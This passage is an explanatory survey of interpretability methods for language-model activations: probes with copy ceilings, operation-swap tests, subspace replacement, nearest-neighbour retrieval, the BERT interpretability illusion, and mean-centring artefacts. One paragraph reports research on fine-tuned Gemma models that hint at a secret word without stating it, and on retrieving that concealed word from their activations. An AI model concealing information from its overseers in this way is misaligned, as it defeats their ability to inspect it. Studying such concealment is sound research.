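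Merin demonstrated the gap between the two probes only for copied tokens. In small transformers trained from scratch, both probes read a computed value almost perfectly at the token where the model held it. But those prompts had no varied wording that could obscure a small signal, so it is still unknown whether computed values in a language model are as hard to read as copied tokens.

### Copies that look like computation

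Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information to answer. Merin added an irrelevant sentence to each question, "Unrelated fact: a nearby park has 43 benches", and varied the last digit of the number. At the last token of the prompt, the minimal-pair probe identified that digit 96% to 100% of the time in Ouro-1.4B. It did at least as well with the colour of the benches. Yet changing the irrelevant number almost never changed the first token of the model's answer.

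The activation at the last token contains information about words and numbers that the model doesn't use, and a reader can mistake a probe's detection of this information for evidence that the model computed a result. Suppose the question is 33 + 14 and only the 4 varies. The last digit of the sum is then always the last digit of 3 plus the varied digit. A probe trained to predict the sum would succeed by reading the copy of the varied digit at the last token, even if the model hadn't added anything.

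Merin varied several digits at once to separate the two. The main test problems have the form a + b − c. For example, a child has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. Ouro-1.4B writes only the answer, 47, not the intermediate 60. Merin measured just before the last digit of the answer to test whether the model had computed a + b by then.

The probe predicts the remainder when a + b is divided by 5, where a, b and c are the last digits of the three numbers. Dividing by 10 would be more natural, but it would make some combinations partly predictable from others. For instance, a + b and a − b are always both odd or both even, so an activation that encoded one would narrow the other from ten possible remainders to five.

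Merin then trained the same probe on a bare list of the input digits, and its accuracy there is the copy ceiling. If the activation holds only separate copies of a and b, a linear probe can't do better on the activation than on the list, so a score above the ceiling means the model has combined the digits in some way. In Ouro-1.4B, the probe's accuracy for a + b was about 21 percentage points above its ceiling. This rules out the mistake in the 33 + 14 example of treating a copied input as a computed sum.

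### Swapping the operation

A score above the ceiling does not show that the model has combined the digits in the way the problem requires. For plain questions of the form "What is A plus B?", a probe at the last prompt token of Ouro-1.4B read the last digit of the sum correctly 71% of the time, against a ceiling of 10%. In a second study, Merin also probed for the difference, which the model doesn't need. The sum scored 37 points above its ceiling, and the difference scored 46 points above its own. The activation apparently held a general mixture of the two numbers, from which a probe could read many combinations.

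The operation swap tests for this. Each sticker problem has a twin in which the friend takes b stickers instead of giving them, so the required first step changes from a + b to a − b. If the model computes that step, the combination that is easier to read should change with it. The results for Ouro-1.4B, in percentage points above the copy ceiling, were:

| Combination | Problems that need a + b | Problems that need a − b |
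|---|---|---|
| a + b | 20.7 | 7.8 |
| a − b | 8.2 | 26.7 |

Let D₊ be the lead of a + b in the first kind of problem, about 12 points, and D₋ the lead of a − b in the second, about 19. The statistic is their average,

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2,

which is 15.7 points. If the model always favoured differences, regardless of the problem, that preference would lower D₊ and raise D₋ by the same amount and cancel out of I. The swap therefore keeps a fixed habit of mixing numbers from passing as a computed step.

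### A bar set on artificial mixtures

A mixture can also change with the operation even if the model never computes the intermediate step, a + b. The answer is a + b − c, so a + b equals the answer plus c. An activation that mixes the answer the model is about to write with a copy of c could therefore make a + b readable.

To see how large this effect can get, Merin built artificial activations containing copies of the inputs, a code for the answer and a general mixture of these digits, but no separate a + b or a − b. The mixture was strong enough to make the needed combination about as readable as in Ouro-1.4B. These activations gave an I of 9 points on average and 14 at most. The real model's 15.7 is only a little higher, and the 5-point threshold Merin had set in advance was clearly too low. Using a threshold based on simulated mixtures avoids the assumption that any signal following the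 operation must be a computed step, but only for the kinds of mixture simulated. Merin could not make one of the three kinds, a random network, match the model's readability.

### The swap test fails its own control

Merin also ran the swap test in a case with a known answer. In one version of the problems from Kudo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B writes a short solution such as "b = 5, a = 6". Just before it writes the 5, the model must represent the value of b in some form. The swap test gave an I of 1.7 points there, below the test's threshold of 5 points.

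The test failed because a linear probe could read almost anything at that token, identifying even random functions of the two operands 99% to 100% of the time. Every combination scored near the maximum, so the needed one could not score much higher than the rest. A low score on this test was therefore not evidence that a model had failed to compute a value.

The replacement measures variance instead of accuracy. It removes from the activation whatever the copies of the inputs can predict, along with the answer where that could interfere, and calculates how much of the remaining variation each combination accounts for. Merin then subtracts the other combination's share from the needed combination's share and divides the difference by the needed combination's share. If the needed combination accounts for 2% of the remaining variation and the other for 1%, in both kinds of problem, the result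 is 0.5.

The idea came from activations on which the first test had already failed, so it needed new controls. With the threshold fixed at 0.30, the score was 0.65 at a later step in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 in Mistral-7B, another open-weight model. None of 420 new artificial mixtures passed. A third control was unusable because the model made too many mistakes.

On the sticker problems, Ouro-1.4B scored 0.63 against a threshold of 0.25, recalculated for that design. On the problems from Kudo and colleagues, the new test neither supported nor excluded an early value for B. Before the written steps, combinations of the operands were 12 to 38 points above the copy ceiling, which on its own would suggest an early value. But the activation matched the difference better than the sum, whichever the problem needed, and only a small part of it depended on the operation.

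### Replacing part of an activation

Even a computed value may play no part in the model's answer. To test for use, Merin takes two problems, replaces part of one activation with the same part of the other, and lets the model continue:

h ← h + UUᵀ(h′ − h).

Here h and h′ are the two activations, and the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace associated with a value. A subspace is a set of directions, like a plane within three-dimensional space. The formula replaces the activation's component in that subspace and leaves the rest unchanged.

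Swapping the answer's subspace at the end of each of the first three loops of Ouro-1.4B changed the written digit to the other problem's in 91% of pairs. Swapping the a + b subspace did so in about 4%, and swapping a random subspace of the same size did so in 0.3%. The random swap tests whether replacing any part of the activation would have the same effect, in which case the change in digit wouldn't show that the model uses a particular value. By the rule fixed in advance, which also compares a + b with a − b, a + b counts as "not used". The 4% is a small but real excess over the random subspace alone, and Merin calls that comparison unclear.

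Copies cause trouble here as well, because the subspace for a computed value can overlap with the one for an input. With the short written solutions, replacing the subspace for b at the end of its equation changed the b that Qwen2.5-7B wrote in 30% of pairs. Replacing only the copied digit's directions changed it in 96%, and replacing the directions for b after removing any overlap with the copy changed it in 2%, so the model was using the operand rather than an early value of b. This copy-controlled replacement prevents a researcher from crediting the computed value with the effect of its input.

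### When a negative result means something

A figure of 2% is informative only if the method would have given a high figure for a value the model does use, which isn't guaranteed. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), an intervention test detected 90% of the directions it should have found in one small language model, Pythia-160M. In the larger Pythia-410M, the directions chosen as positive controls often had the wrong effect, so a negative result there would have been little evidence that the model didn't use the direction tested.

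To create a known case, Merin trained five small transformers on a task with an intermediate value that the models never write. A separate search had located the token where each model holds the value. In all five, replacing the value's subspace at that token changed the answer 60 to 98 percentage points more often than replacing a random subspace. Five similar models whose task didn't need the value gave no false positives.

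The copy control also had a weakness in the same models. Removing the overlap with both operands left only 26% to 44% of the value's directions, and replacement then detected the value in just three of the five models. In a fourth, the result was "not used", although replacing the full subspace changed the answer in 97% of pairs. For the problems from Kudo and colleagues, the control left 75% to 85% of b's directions when the model wrote out its steps, but only 35% to 54% when it answered directly, so the negative result for direct answers is weak.

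Replacing whole activations avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on finding the right subspace. For direct answers, Merin used pairs of problems in which one operand of b differed. Replacing the activations at that operand's own token changed the answer as predicted in 88% to 90% of pairs. Replacing them at the five tokens between b's equation and the final token before the answer did so in at most 0.3%, so the model doesn't appear to carry a computed value of b through those tokens. The result was less clear in a follow-up with pairs whose answers also differed, where the figure was about 8%.

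The capital-city prompts served as a positive control in a full-sized pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, because replacing whole activations had already shown that the model uses the country at the city's name and not at the last token. Copy-controlled replacement gave the same result for 1,038 cities in 25 countries. At the city's name, replacing the country's subspace changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of prompts, close to the 85% for the whole activation. Replacing a random subspace or a subspace for the name's spelling did so in 0%. At the last token, where the country was readable but not used, the rate was 0% for every replacement in the layers tested.

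*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap with a different method. It broke down a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

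Even with good controls, a failed replacement is evidence only about the subspace, position and strength tested, so *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends reporting this as "not established". In the sticker problems, Ouro-1.4B could have computed a + b at an earlier token and read it from there. Merin looked at the end of the sentence that introduces b and found no clear sign of a running total. But replacing the whole activation there had almost no effect on the answer either, so the test couldn't determine whether the model had computed the sum earlier.

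### Where the method applies

The minimal-pair probe needs at least one other version of the same prompt, and works best with all the other versions. These are easy to write when a digit or a colour in a test question changes, but much harder when the tone of a long document changes. A monitor that has to judge each incoming prompt by itself cannot use the probe.

The evidence comes from one independent researcher's preprint, on short problems and models of at most about 7 billion parameters. Merin fixed the decision rules in advance for most of the main tests and lists the status of every analysis, including the ones that failed. However, some rules changed. In the first sticker study, a + b led its best competitor by 11.8 points when the rule required 15, so the result was unclear. The second study lowered the requirement to 2.5 points, and a + b met it with a lead of 7.5. The later finding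 that Ouro's activations follow the operation is also less certain than a score of 0.63 suggests, because it requires a lead in both kinds of problem, and the lead in problems that need a + b is so small that a 99% confidence interval would include zero.

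## Describing a vector by its nearest examples in a corpus

Nearest-neighbour retrieval describes an activation by the corpus examples with the most similar activations. Unlike probes and minimal pairs, it doesn't require the researcher to choose a feature in advance, such as a digit or the sentiment of a review. For example, if the closest matches to "bank" in a new sentence come from texts about shores and riversides, the activation probably encodes the riverbank meaning, even if nobody trained a probe for it.

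### The procedure and its cost

The researcher runs the model on every text in a corpus and stores the activation at each token and each chosen layer, along with the source text. To describe a query vector q, the researcher scores every stored vector r, usually by its cosine similarity to q, and reads the k highest-scoring tokens in context. The method requires no training. Each stored activation reflects the words before its token, so the one at "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" contains information about the tower.

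Storage is the main resource this method needs. A million activations with 4,096 coordinates take about 4 GB per layer at one byte per coordinate. *LatentLens*, the source of the church-tower example, used 2.99 million captions from Visual Genome, a collection of short descriptions of image regions. It kept at most 20 activations for each vocabulary token at each of eight layers, which took about 26 GB per model. Processing the captions took about two hours on a GPU, or 13 hours including building the index. A search takes about 29 milliseconds per image.

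A store of ordinary documents can be much larger. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) kept every token from about 3,900 documents, which gave 26 million activations for one layer of Gemma-2-9B, or roughly 190 GB at two bytes per coordinate. Their approximate search avoids comparing the query with every stored vector.

### Text neighbours for image patches

The largest test of retrieval, in *LatentLens*, covered 15 vision-language models. In these models, an image encoder turns each patch of a picture into a vector, a small network called a connector converts that vector to the language model's input format, and the language model processes the result like a token. Nine of the models paired each of three language models with each of three image encoders, with only the connector trained. The other six were existing models.

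GPT-5 judged 100 random patches per model, using the picture with the patch marked and the words at the five nearest text activations. A patch counted as interpretable if at least one word described something in the patch, a related concept or something elsewhere in the picture. Averaged over models and layers, GPT-5 judged 68% of patches interpretable with these retrieved words, 32% with embedding neighbours (the vocabulary tokens whose input vectors are most similar to the activation) and 24% with the logit lens.

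To validate the judge, the researchers rated 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with it on 84.4%. Some agreement would happen by chance, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from how often each side answers yes. Their κ of 0.68 implies a p_e of about 51%, so the judge closed about two thirds of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the judge applied the criterion much as the researchers did, but the criterion itself is generous.

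A random baseline would show how generous the judging is, but the study doesn't report how often the judge accepts five words retrieved for a random vector or for the wrong patch. Two of its training experiments are close to such a baseline. In one combination of encoder and language model, the judge accepted 11.7% of patches after only 100 of the connector's 12,000 training steps. When the same combination was trained only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, it scored about 38%. The accepted words were the same few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside", and none of the top-five neighbours matched those of the captioning model. Generic words can therefore produce a substantial score. They are unlikely to account for all of the 72% this combination reached after normal training, but the 68% average is not the share of patches with a specific,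 correct description.

The corpus-size test supports this reading. In three of the models, the score changed little as the researchers removed most of the stored activations:

| Share of stored activations | Patches judged interpretable |
|---|---|
| 100% | 71.6% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 0.1% | 58.4% |

Researchers can therefore work with 1% of the store, about 250 MB. But a thousandth of the store has less detail than the whole, so the small drop also shows that the judge gives credit for approximate words. The measure is better at showing whether a patch has any recognisable meaning than how precise its description is.

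### Low scores that belong to the method

All three methods were applied to the same activations. When Llama-3-8B received patches from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without any text, 7.2% of the patches were interpretable with the logit lens and 77.4% with retrieval. The low figure was due to the logit lens rather than the model, but a researcher who had only that figure might have concluded that the language model represents images in a form unrelated to words.

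The choice of reference vectors may be part of the explanation. The other two methods compare every activation with one fixed vector per token, taken from the model's input or output. The retrieved neighbours showed that patches entering the language model most resembled text activations from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. A store limited to the query's own layer would also have missed many of these matches.

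A low retrieval score can also be caused by the method. On two larger existing models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, retrieval scored only 33% to 35%. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) compared retrieval with a lens built from the model's own weights. They found the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between positions) that the model uses to read printed words in pictures. They combined these heads' weights into one matrix and applied it to each activation before the logit lens. With the same judging method, their lens matched retrieval on three models and scored 40.5 points higher on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, averaged over layers. Krojer also led the earlier study, so the criticism doesn't come from a rival group. The earlier study's 33% to 35% scores are lower bounds on what is readable, as the logit lens scores were.

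Neither a high nor a low score shows what the model uses. An experiment for *LatentLens* deleted interpretable and uninterpretable patches to compare the effects on captions, but the paper omits the results as too preliminary.

### When the query is a difference vector

No text produces a difference vector as its activation. Subtraction removes the topic and everything else the two prompts share, while every stored activation still includes its own text's topic and other content. In the earlier algebraic example, an activation with a topic part of length 50 and a concept part of length 0.6 has a cosine of only about 0.01 with the concept direction. There are two ways around this mismatch.

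The first is to rank the corpus by projection. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) projects activations onto the line through the positive and negative averages. If d̄ is the mean difference and m is the midpoint between the two averages, the position of an activation a along this line can be written as

p(a) = (a − m) · d̄ / ‖d̄‖².

This score is 1/2 at the positive average and −1/2 at the negative average. Changing m shifts every position's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

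The researcher has to read both ends of the ranking, because the vector is a difference between two sets of examples. If the vector comes from polite and rude requests and thank-you letters are at the top, insults at the bottom would support interpreting it as politeness, while computer code there would suggest that it separates conversation from other text.

Projection finds whole texts that lie far along the direction for any reason. This can expose an unexpected correlate, but it fails when the feature is a small part of the activation. In Merin's arithmetic prompts, the standard deviation along the digit's own directions was about ten times larger from the questions than from the digit. The correlation between an activation's projection and the digit's contribution would then be 1/√101, or about 0.1. Assuming normal distributions, an example four standard deviations above average, roughly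 the top one in 30,000, would have a digit contribution only 0.4 standard deviations above average. The questions, rather than the digits, would therefore mostly determine which examples top the list.

The second way is to build a corpus of difference vectors and search it by cosine similarity. Subtraction removes the shared content from both the query and the stored vectors, and each result is a pair of texts, not a single text. For "great" minus "terrible", the nearest result might be "superb" minus "dreadful", or "fair" minus "unfair". Zhou and colleagues produced similarity lists of this kind. This method finds edits that change the activation in a similar way, so it can detect a small feature that projection misses. But minimal pairs rarely occur in ordinary text, so the results are limited to the kinds of edit that someone has written.

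*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) automatically matches each token's activation in responses from a positive data set to the most similar activation in the same batch from a negative data set, then subtracts. This is meant to cancel the token's contribution and keep the difference in context. These comparisons are looser than minimal pairs because one negative activation can match several positive ones, and the two contexts may also differ in ways other than the chosen feature.

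Searching ordinary activations with a difference sometimes works anyway. Balasubramanian and Feizi studied 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They queried their store with either the fine-tuned model's activation or its difference from the original model's, and the difference worked slightly better. At best, a language model reading the neighbours from a single query named the secret word or a related one 73% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained to answer questions about activations. The secret word was probably a large part of these differences, but the property that a subtle minimal pair isolates may not be a large part of its difference.

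Networks trained to describe activations in words have the same mismatch. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a network trained on single activations. The goal is to apply it to differences, so the first experiment tests whether adding and subtracting activations changes the descriptions correspondingly. Retrieval needs a similar test, such as searching with differences whose meaning is already known.

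### The interpretability illusion in BERT

A coherent list of examples can be persuasive even when the direction behind it has no particular meaning. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by ranking about 625,000 sentences from four data sets by the value of a single neuron, which amounts to projecting them onto one coordinate. They took this value from the final layer, at the token BERT places at the start of each sentence.

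Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list alone would have suggested a clear interpretation, but the three interpretations have nothing in common.

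To find out how often this happens, two researchers rated each list of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random.

| Source of the list | Lists rated | Both raters saw a pattern | Raters disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern in the top ten is no evidence that a neuron has a special meaning. But the raters agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the random sets, so they were not simply imagining the patterns.

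Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the effect to clustering. Sentences with similar content have similar activations, so the ten sentences farthest along any direction are likely to come from one or a few clusters. Each of the four data sets also occupies its own region of the activation space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The clusters at the edge therefore differ between data sets. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four data sets.

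They also found some directions with a consistent meaning. They divided each data set into five equal groups by a neuron's value and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any one data set, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word combinations, against 1.7% expected from random ordering. It held in all four data sets for only 1.9%. Chance would give less than one in a million, but most of the trends in a single data set still did not carry over to the others.

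The warning applies most directly to neurons, probe directions and difference vectors. When the query is the activation of a real text, clustering makes retrieval work, because the neighbours come from the same part of the space as the query. The researcher can also compare the neighbours with the original text or picture, as the judge did for image patches. A random direction has no original to compare with, so a researcher could mistake any coherent theme among its neighbours for a finding.

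BERT is an old model, and the study examined only sentence-level activations, mainly in the last layer. Korznikov and colleagues reported a parallel result from a newer model, in which partly random autoencoders received high interpretability scores. Their result is not a replication, because they used an automated measure instead of reading top-ten lists.

### Why neighbours can be uninformative

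Retrieval always returns k results, even for a meaningless query. Among a million random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the best match to a random query has a cosine of about 0.08. If the vectors varied in only 100 dimensions, that cosine would be about 0.45. Real activations are concentrated in some dimensions more than others, so a researcher can't tell from the dimension count alone whether a cosine of 0.3 is a close match. In several of the vision-language models, the best-match cosines had two peaks, at about 0.15 to 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.4. The lower group may contain background patches with no good description, but retrieval still returned five neighbours for each.

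The corpus also limits what retrieval can find. Balasubramanian and Feizi tried to identify the main concepts in summaries of US congressional bills, but their store had few legal texts and returned nothing close to the bills' subjects. Adding a small set of legal documents, none of them from the test data, restored good performance. Nouns made up 45% to 50% of the neighbours of image patches, and the researchers suspect this is partly because Visual Genome emphasizes objects. A corpus of action descriptions might have returned more verbs for the same activations.

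Missing examples can hide a feature even when the model responds to it strongly. In one case in *From Input to Output* (2026), an agent had to explain a sparse autoencoder feature using 45 stored examples, most of which showed the English word "the". When the researchers tried the whole vocabulary in short test sentences, 22 tokens activated the feature. None of them were in the stored examples, though they may well have been in the underlying corpus. These tokens and related forms in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew showed a pattern of expressions for location.

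Keeping only 20 contexts for each token can also make the best match depend on which contexts were kept. For 20 image patches, *LatentLens* used GPT-4o to repeatedly rewrite the words before the matched token and kept the versions with the highest cosine similarity. This improved the best match for 17 patches. In one case, the score rose from 0.415 for "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof" to 0.463 for "grand arched beige building". In seven cases, the best match changed to a different token from the original top five.

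Some stored vectors are neighbours of almost everything, a problem known as hubness. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) found it in systems that search for videos from text descriptions, where a few videos appeared in the results very often and others never did. Hubs are easy to detect by counting how often each vector is returned. If 10,000 varied queries each return five results from a million vectors, the average vector appears 0.05 times. If one vector appears 500 times, its appearance in the results is little evidence about any particular query.

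A stored vector near the average direction can become a hub because all activations share that component. One simple correction takes the cosine similarity s(q, r) and subtracts the stored vector's average similarity to a set of unrelated queries b_1 to b_n:

s′(q, r) = s(q, r) − [s(b_1, r) + … + s(b_n, r)] / n.

If all queries have length 1, this correction gives the same ranking as subtracting the average of the unrelated queries from q. Many other corrections are more elaborate, but *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out that researchers have paid little attention to whether hubs are always a nuisance. A frequent result may reflect something common in language, so a researcher should inspect hubs before removing them.

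Projection can also return the same sentences for many directions, because it favours unusual activations. In the BERT study, the 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. Removing these outliers did not remove the illusion, but a researcher who sees the same sentence under many directions shouldn't count it as separate evidence for each.

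A vector's nearest neighbours may match its token instead of its meaning. For "bank" in a sentence about a river, the nearest activations could all be at the word "bank", including some from sentences about money. Excluding examples of the same token is a simple test. If the remaining neighbours include "shore" and "riverside", the match involves more than the word's identity. Comparing the retrieved context with a random context for the same token tests whether the retrieved context adds anything. In a sample of 50 interpretable patches, *LatentLens* judged that the context helped in 64% of cases compared with the word alone, made no difference in 28% and misled in 8%.

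Punctuation and function words can produce false matches because their activations form tight clusters. Balasubramanian and Feizi gave their agent an option to exclude them. Position can also produce a false match, for instance if every neighbour is the first token of its text. Restricting the search to other positions shows whether the theme remains.

### Checking a list of neighbours

The first check is to repeat the search on a second corpus with a different style and subject matter. If a sentiment direction was found with film reviews, a corpus of letters or news reports is a better choice than more reviews. The examples will differ, but praise should still be at one end and criticism at the other. If the theme changes, the description applies only to the original corpus. If the theme doesn't appear, the second corpus may contain too few suitable texts, so it helps to add some known examples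 and see where they rank.

To judge a similarity score, the researcher draws perhaps 1,000 random queries, records the best cosine for each, and counts how many are at least as high as the real query's. The random queries should resemble the real one in everything but the claimed feature. Vectors with independent random coordinates tend to score too low for a fair comparison, because they mostly point in directions where activations hardly vary. For a difference vector, differences between unrelated activations at the same layer are a fairer choice. For a mean difference, the researcher can randomly flip the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, which keeps the same texts and edits but removes their consistent direction.

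A high similarity does not guarantee a meaningful description, so people also have to read the lists. In a blind rating, they read real lists mixed with lists from random or sign-flipped directions, without knowing which are which. Including sets of random examples, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, shows how readily the raters see patterns. Each list needs at least two raters because people differ a great deal; in the BERT study, one rater found 23 patterns in 40 lists, while another found 40 patterns in 25 lists. Detecting a difference between 80% and 50% with reasonable reliability takes about 40 lists of each kind, and smaller differences take many more.

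A language model can do the rating more cheaply, but it also needs control lists. *LatentLens* gave its judge single words instead of full captions, partly because the judge sometimes found associations that were not there when given captions.

Asking whether a list has a pattern is a weak test because random directions pass it easily. A stricter test gives the rater the original text, or the minimal pair, and four lists, only one of which came from that query, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The wrong lists should come from queries on similar topics, or the rater could choose correctly from the topic alone. For image patches, the equivalent is to show the judge words retrieved for a patch in a different picture. If the judge accepted 30% of those, a score of 68% on the correct words would still be evidence of readable content, but much of that score would be due to the judge accepting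 any plausible list of words.

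## Subtracting the mean

The sentences about cooking and tax law had a cosine of 0.99 because every activation in that example had the same 10 units along one axis. The average of many activations contains those 10 units too, so subtracting it removes them. The researcher collects activations r_1 to r_N from a reference set of texts, at the same layer as the activations under study, computes

m = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_N) / N,

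and takes cosines between the centred vectors a − m instead of the raw vectors a.

### The size of the common component

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, measured the common component of older word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence. The average vector was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical word vector. Subtracting it and removing the two or three directions along which the word vectors varied most improved the agreement between cosines and people's ratings of word similarity by 2.3% on average.

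*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reports a larger component in GPT-2, an early transformer. Two random words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. An average cosine of 0.95 between occurrences of one word in different sentences therefore suggests a small effect of context only if the average for random words is much lower. If random words average 0.99, the occurrences of that word are less alike than unrelated words.

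The random-pair cosine follows from the size of the mean. Two activations drawn at random have an average dot product of m · m, so if all activations have length L, their average cosine is

‖m‖² / L².

A mean 90% as long as a typical activation therefore gives a cosine of 0.81. The formula fits measurements by Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, who reported both quantities for every layer of three models:

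| Model | Length of mean ÷ average length | That ratio squared | Measured random-pair cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.97–0.99 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| CodeLlama | 0.85–0.99 | 0.72–0.98 | 0.74–0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.92–0.97 | 0.85–0.94 | 0.84–0.95 |

Other current models give similar values. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between random pairs in 21 models, including the Qwen3 family and SmolLM3.

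*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a much smaller common component in Phi-2. The mean was 33% to 44% as long as a typical activation, which by the formula gives a cosine of 0.11 to 0.19. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of vectors. Diera and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a program, which shrinks whatever is specific to one token and leaves the common component at full length. Tuomi used single tokens and skipped the first 16 of each text.

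Models acquire much of this mean component during training. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-0.6B model from scratch and found that the mean generally grew relative to the activations. Among the largest 0.1% of activation values in deep layers, the mean's median share of the squared value rose from almost nothing to about 95%.

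Most units inside a layer stay off by default, and Tuomi's experiments suggest that in Phi-2 the common component keeps them off far more than the model's explicit bias parameters do. Deleting the component at one layer of the running model changed the next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence, 11 to 71 times as much as an equally large deletion along a random direction. A component can therefore be common to all texts and still matter to the model's behaviour. Subtracting the mean from stored activations doesn't change that behaviour, because the model has already finished its computation.

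### Dominant dimensions

Sometimes a single coordinate accounts for most of the mean. *All Bark and No Bite* found that one coordinate in the last layer of XLNet, a 2019 model, had an average value of 180, while the others averaged −0.08. In the two preceding layers, one coordinate contributed at least 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens.

Subtracting the mean corrects for a large coordinate that is nearly constant, but not for one that varies a lot. Suppose each centred activation has either 20 or −20 on one axis and an unrelated part of length 5 on the others. Two activations with the same sign on that axis have a cosine of about 400/425, or 0.94, and two with opposite signs have about −0.94. The average over all pairs is near 0, so centring appears to have worked, but each cosine depends almost entirely on whether the signs match.

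*All Bark and No Bite* compared several corrections using human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still determined which words were similar. Standardization was the most consistent correction. It also divides each coordinate j by its standard deviation,

z_j = (a_j − m_j) / σ_j,

so a coordinate that varies by 20 has no more weight than one that varies by 1. The drawback is that standardization also magnifies coordinates that hardly vary, whether or not they carry useful information.

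Newer models differ widely in this respect. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest values in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, against 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The random-pair cosine does not show this difference. Holmström and colleagues measured 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but at the layer where languages overlapped most, accounting for 98% of the variance took 3,477 directions in OPT and two in Qwen. A researcher should therefore also report the share of variance in the top few directions.

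Extreme values often occur at the first token of a text, and they are hard to eliminate by changing a model's design. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), small models rebuilt the first-token outlier even when they had a separate, protected channel for their answer. These tokens can distort a reference mean. If one reference activation in 100 has a value of 8,000 in some coordinate and the rest are near 0, the mean there is about 80. Subtracting it gives every ordinary activation a value of about −80 in that coordinate, which creates a new common component. Leaving the first few tokens of each text out of the reference set prevents this.

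A large common component does not distort every analysis. Holmström and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 1, how often a token's five nearest neighbours came from other languages. Subtracting the mean changed this score by only 0.003 on average. When the common component raises all cosines by about the same amount, their ranking hardly changes.

### Results that centring forces

Subtracting the mean of two different vectors from each of them always gives a cosine of −1, because centring a and b on their own mean leaves (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or 0.98. Their mean is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. A researcher could easily mistake this result for evidence that two features which looked almost identical are opposites.

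More vectors weaken this artefact without removing it. Suppose n vectors all have length ℓ after centring on their own mean. They sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

0 = nℓ² + ℓ² Σ cos(i, j), summed over all i ≠ j.

The sum has n(n − 1) terms and must equal −n, so the average cosine is

−1 / (n − 1).

This is −0.5 for three vectors, −0.11 for ten and −0.01 for 100. By the same argument, each vector's cosines with the others must sum to −1, so every vector has the same average cosine with the rest.

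This matters for Diera and colleagues' question of whether code models treat one programming language as central. They subtracted the mean of all the programs under comparison, averaged the centred activations for each of 11 languages and compared the averages. They found groups of related languages but no universal centre. If the 11 averages had equal lengths and equal numbers of programs, every language would have an average cosine of exactly −0.1 with the other ten, whatever the model does. Real averages are less regular, so this constraint holds only approximately, and individual cosines can still show which languages are close. But failing to find a centre this way is weak evidence that there isn't one. Their separate retrieval test provides better evidence, because several languages worked about equally well as intermediates between two others.

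Leaving each vector out of its own mean does not help. Subtracting the average of the other n − 1 vectors gives

n/(n − 1) × (a_i − m),

which points in the same direction as before, so all the cosines stay the same.

The mean should come from a separate reference set instead. If the reference mean is (8, 0), the two vectors become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6, because both have more of the first component than ordinary texts do. If it is (10, 0), the cosine is −1 again, but the subtraction no longer forces that result. The reference set has to be large enough, because the same sampling error is in both vectors and makes them look more alike. For unrelated vectors that vary as much as the reference activations, this adds about 1/(N + 1) to the cosine, or 0.09 with ten reference activations and 0.01 with 100.

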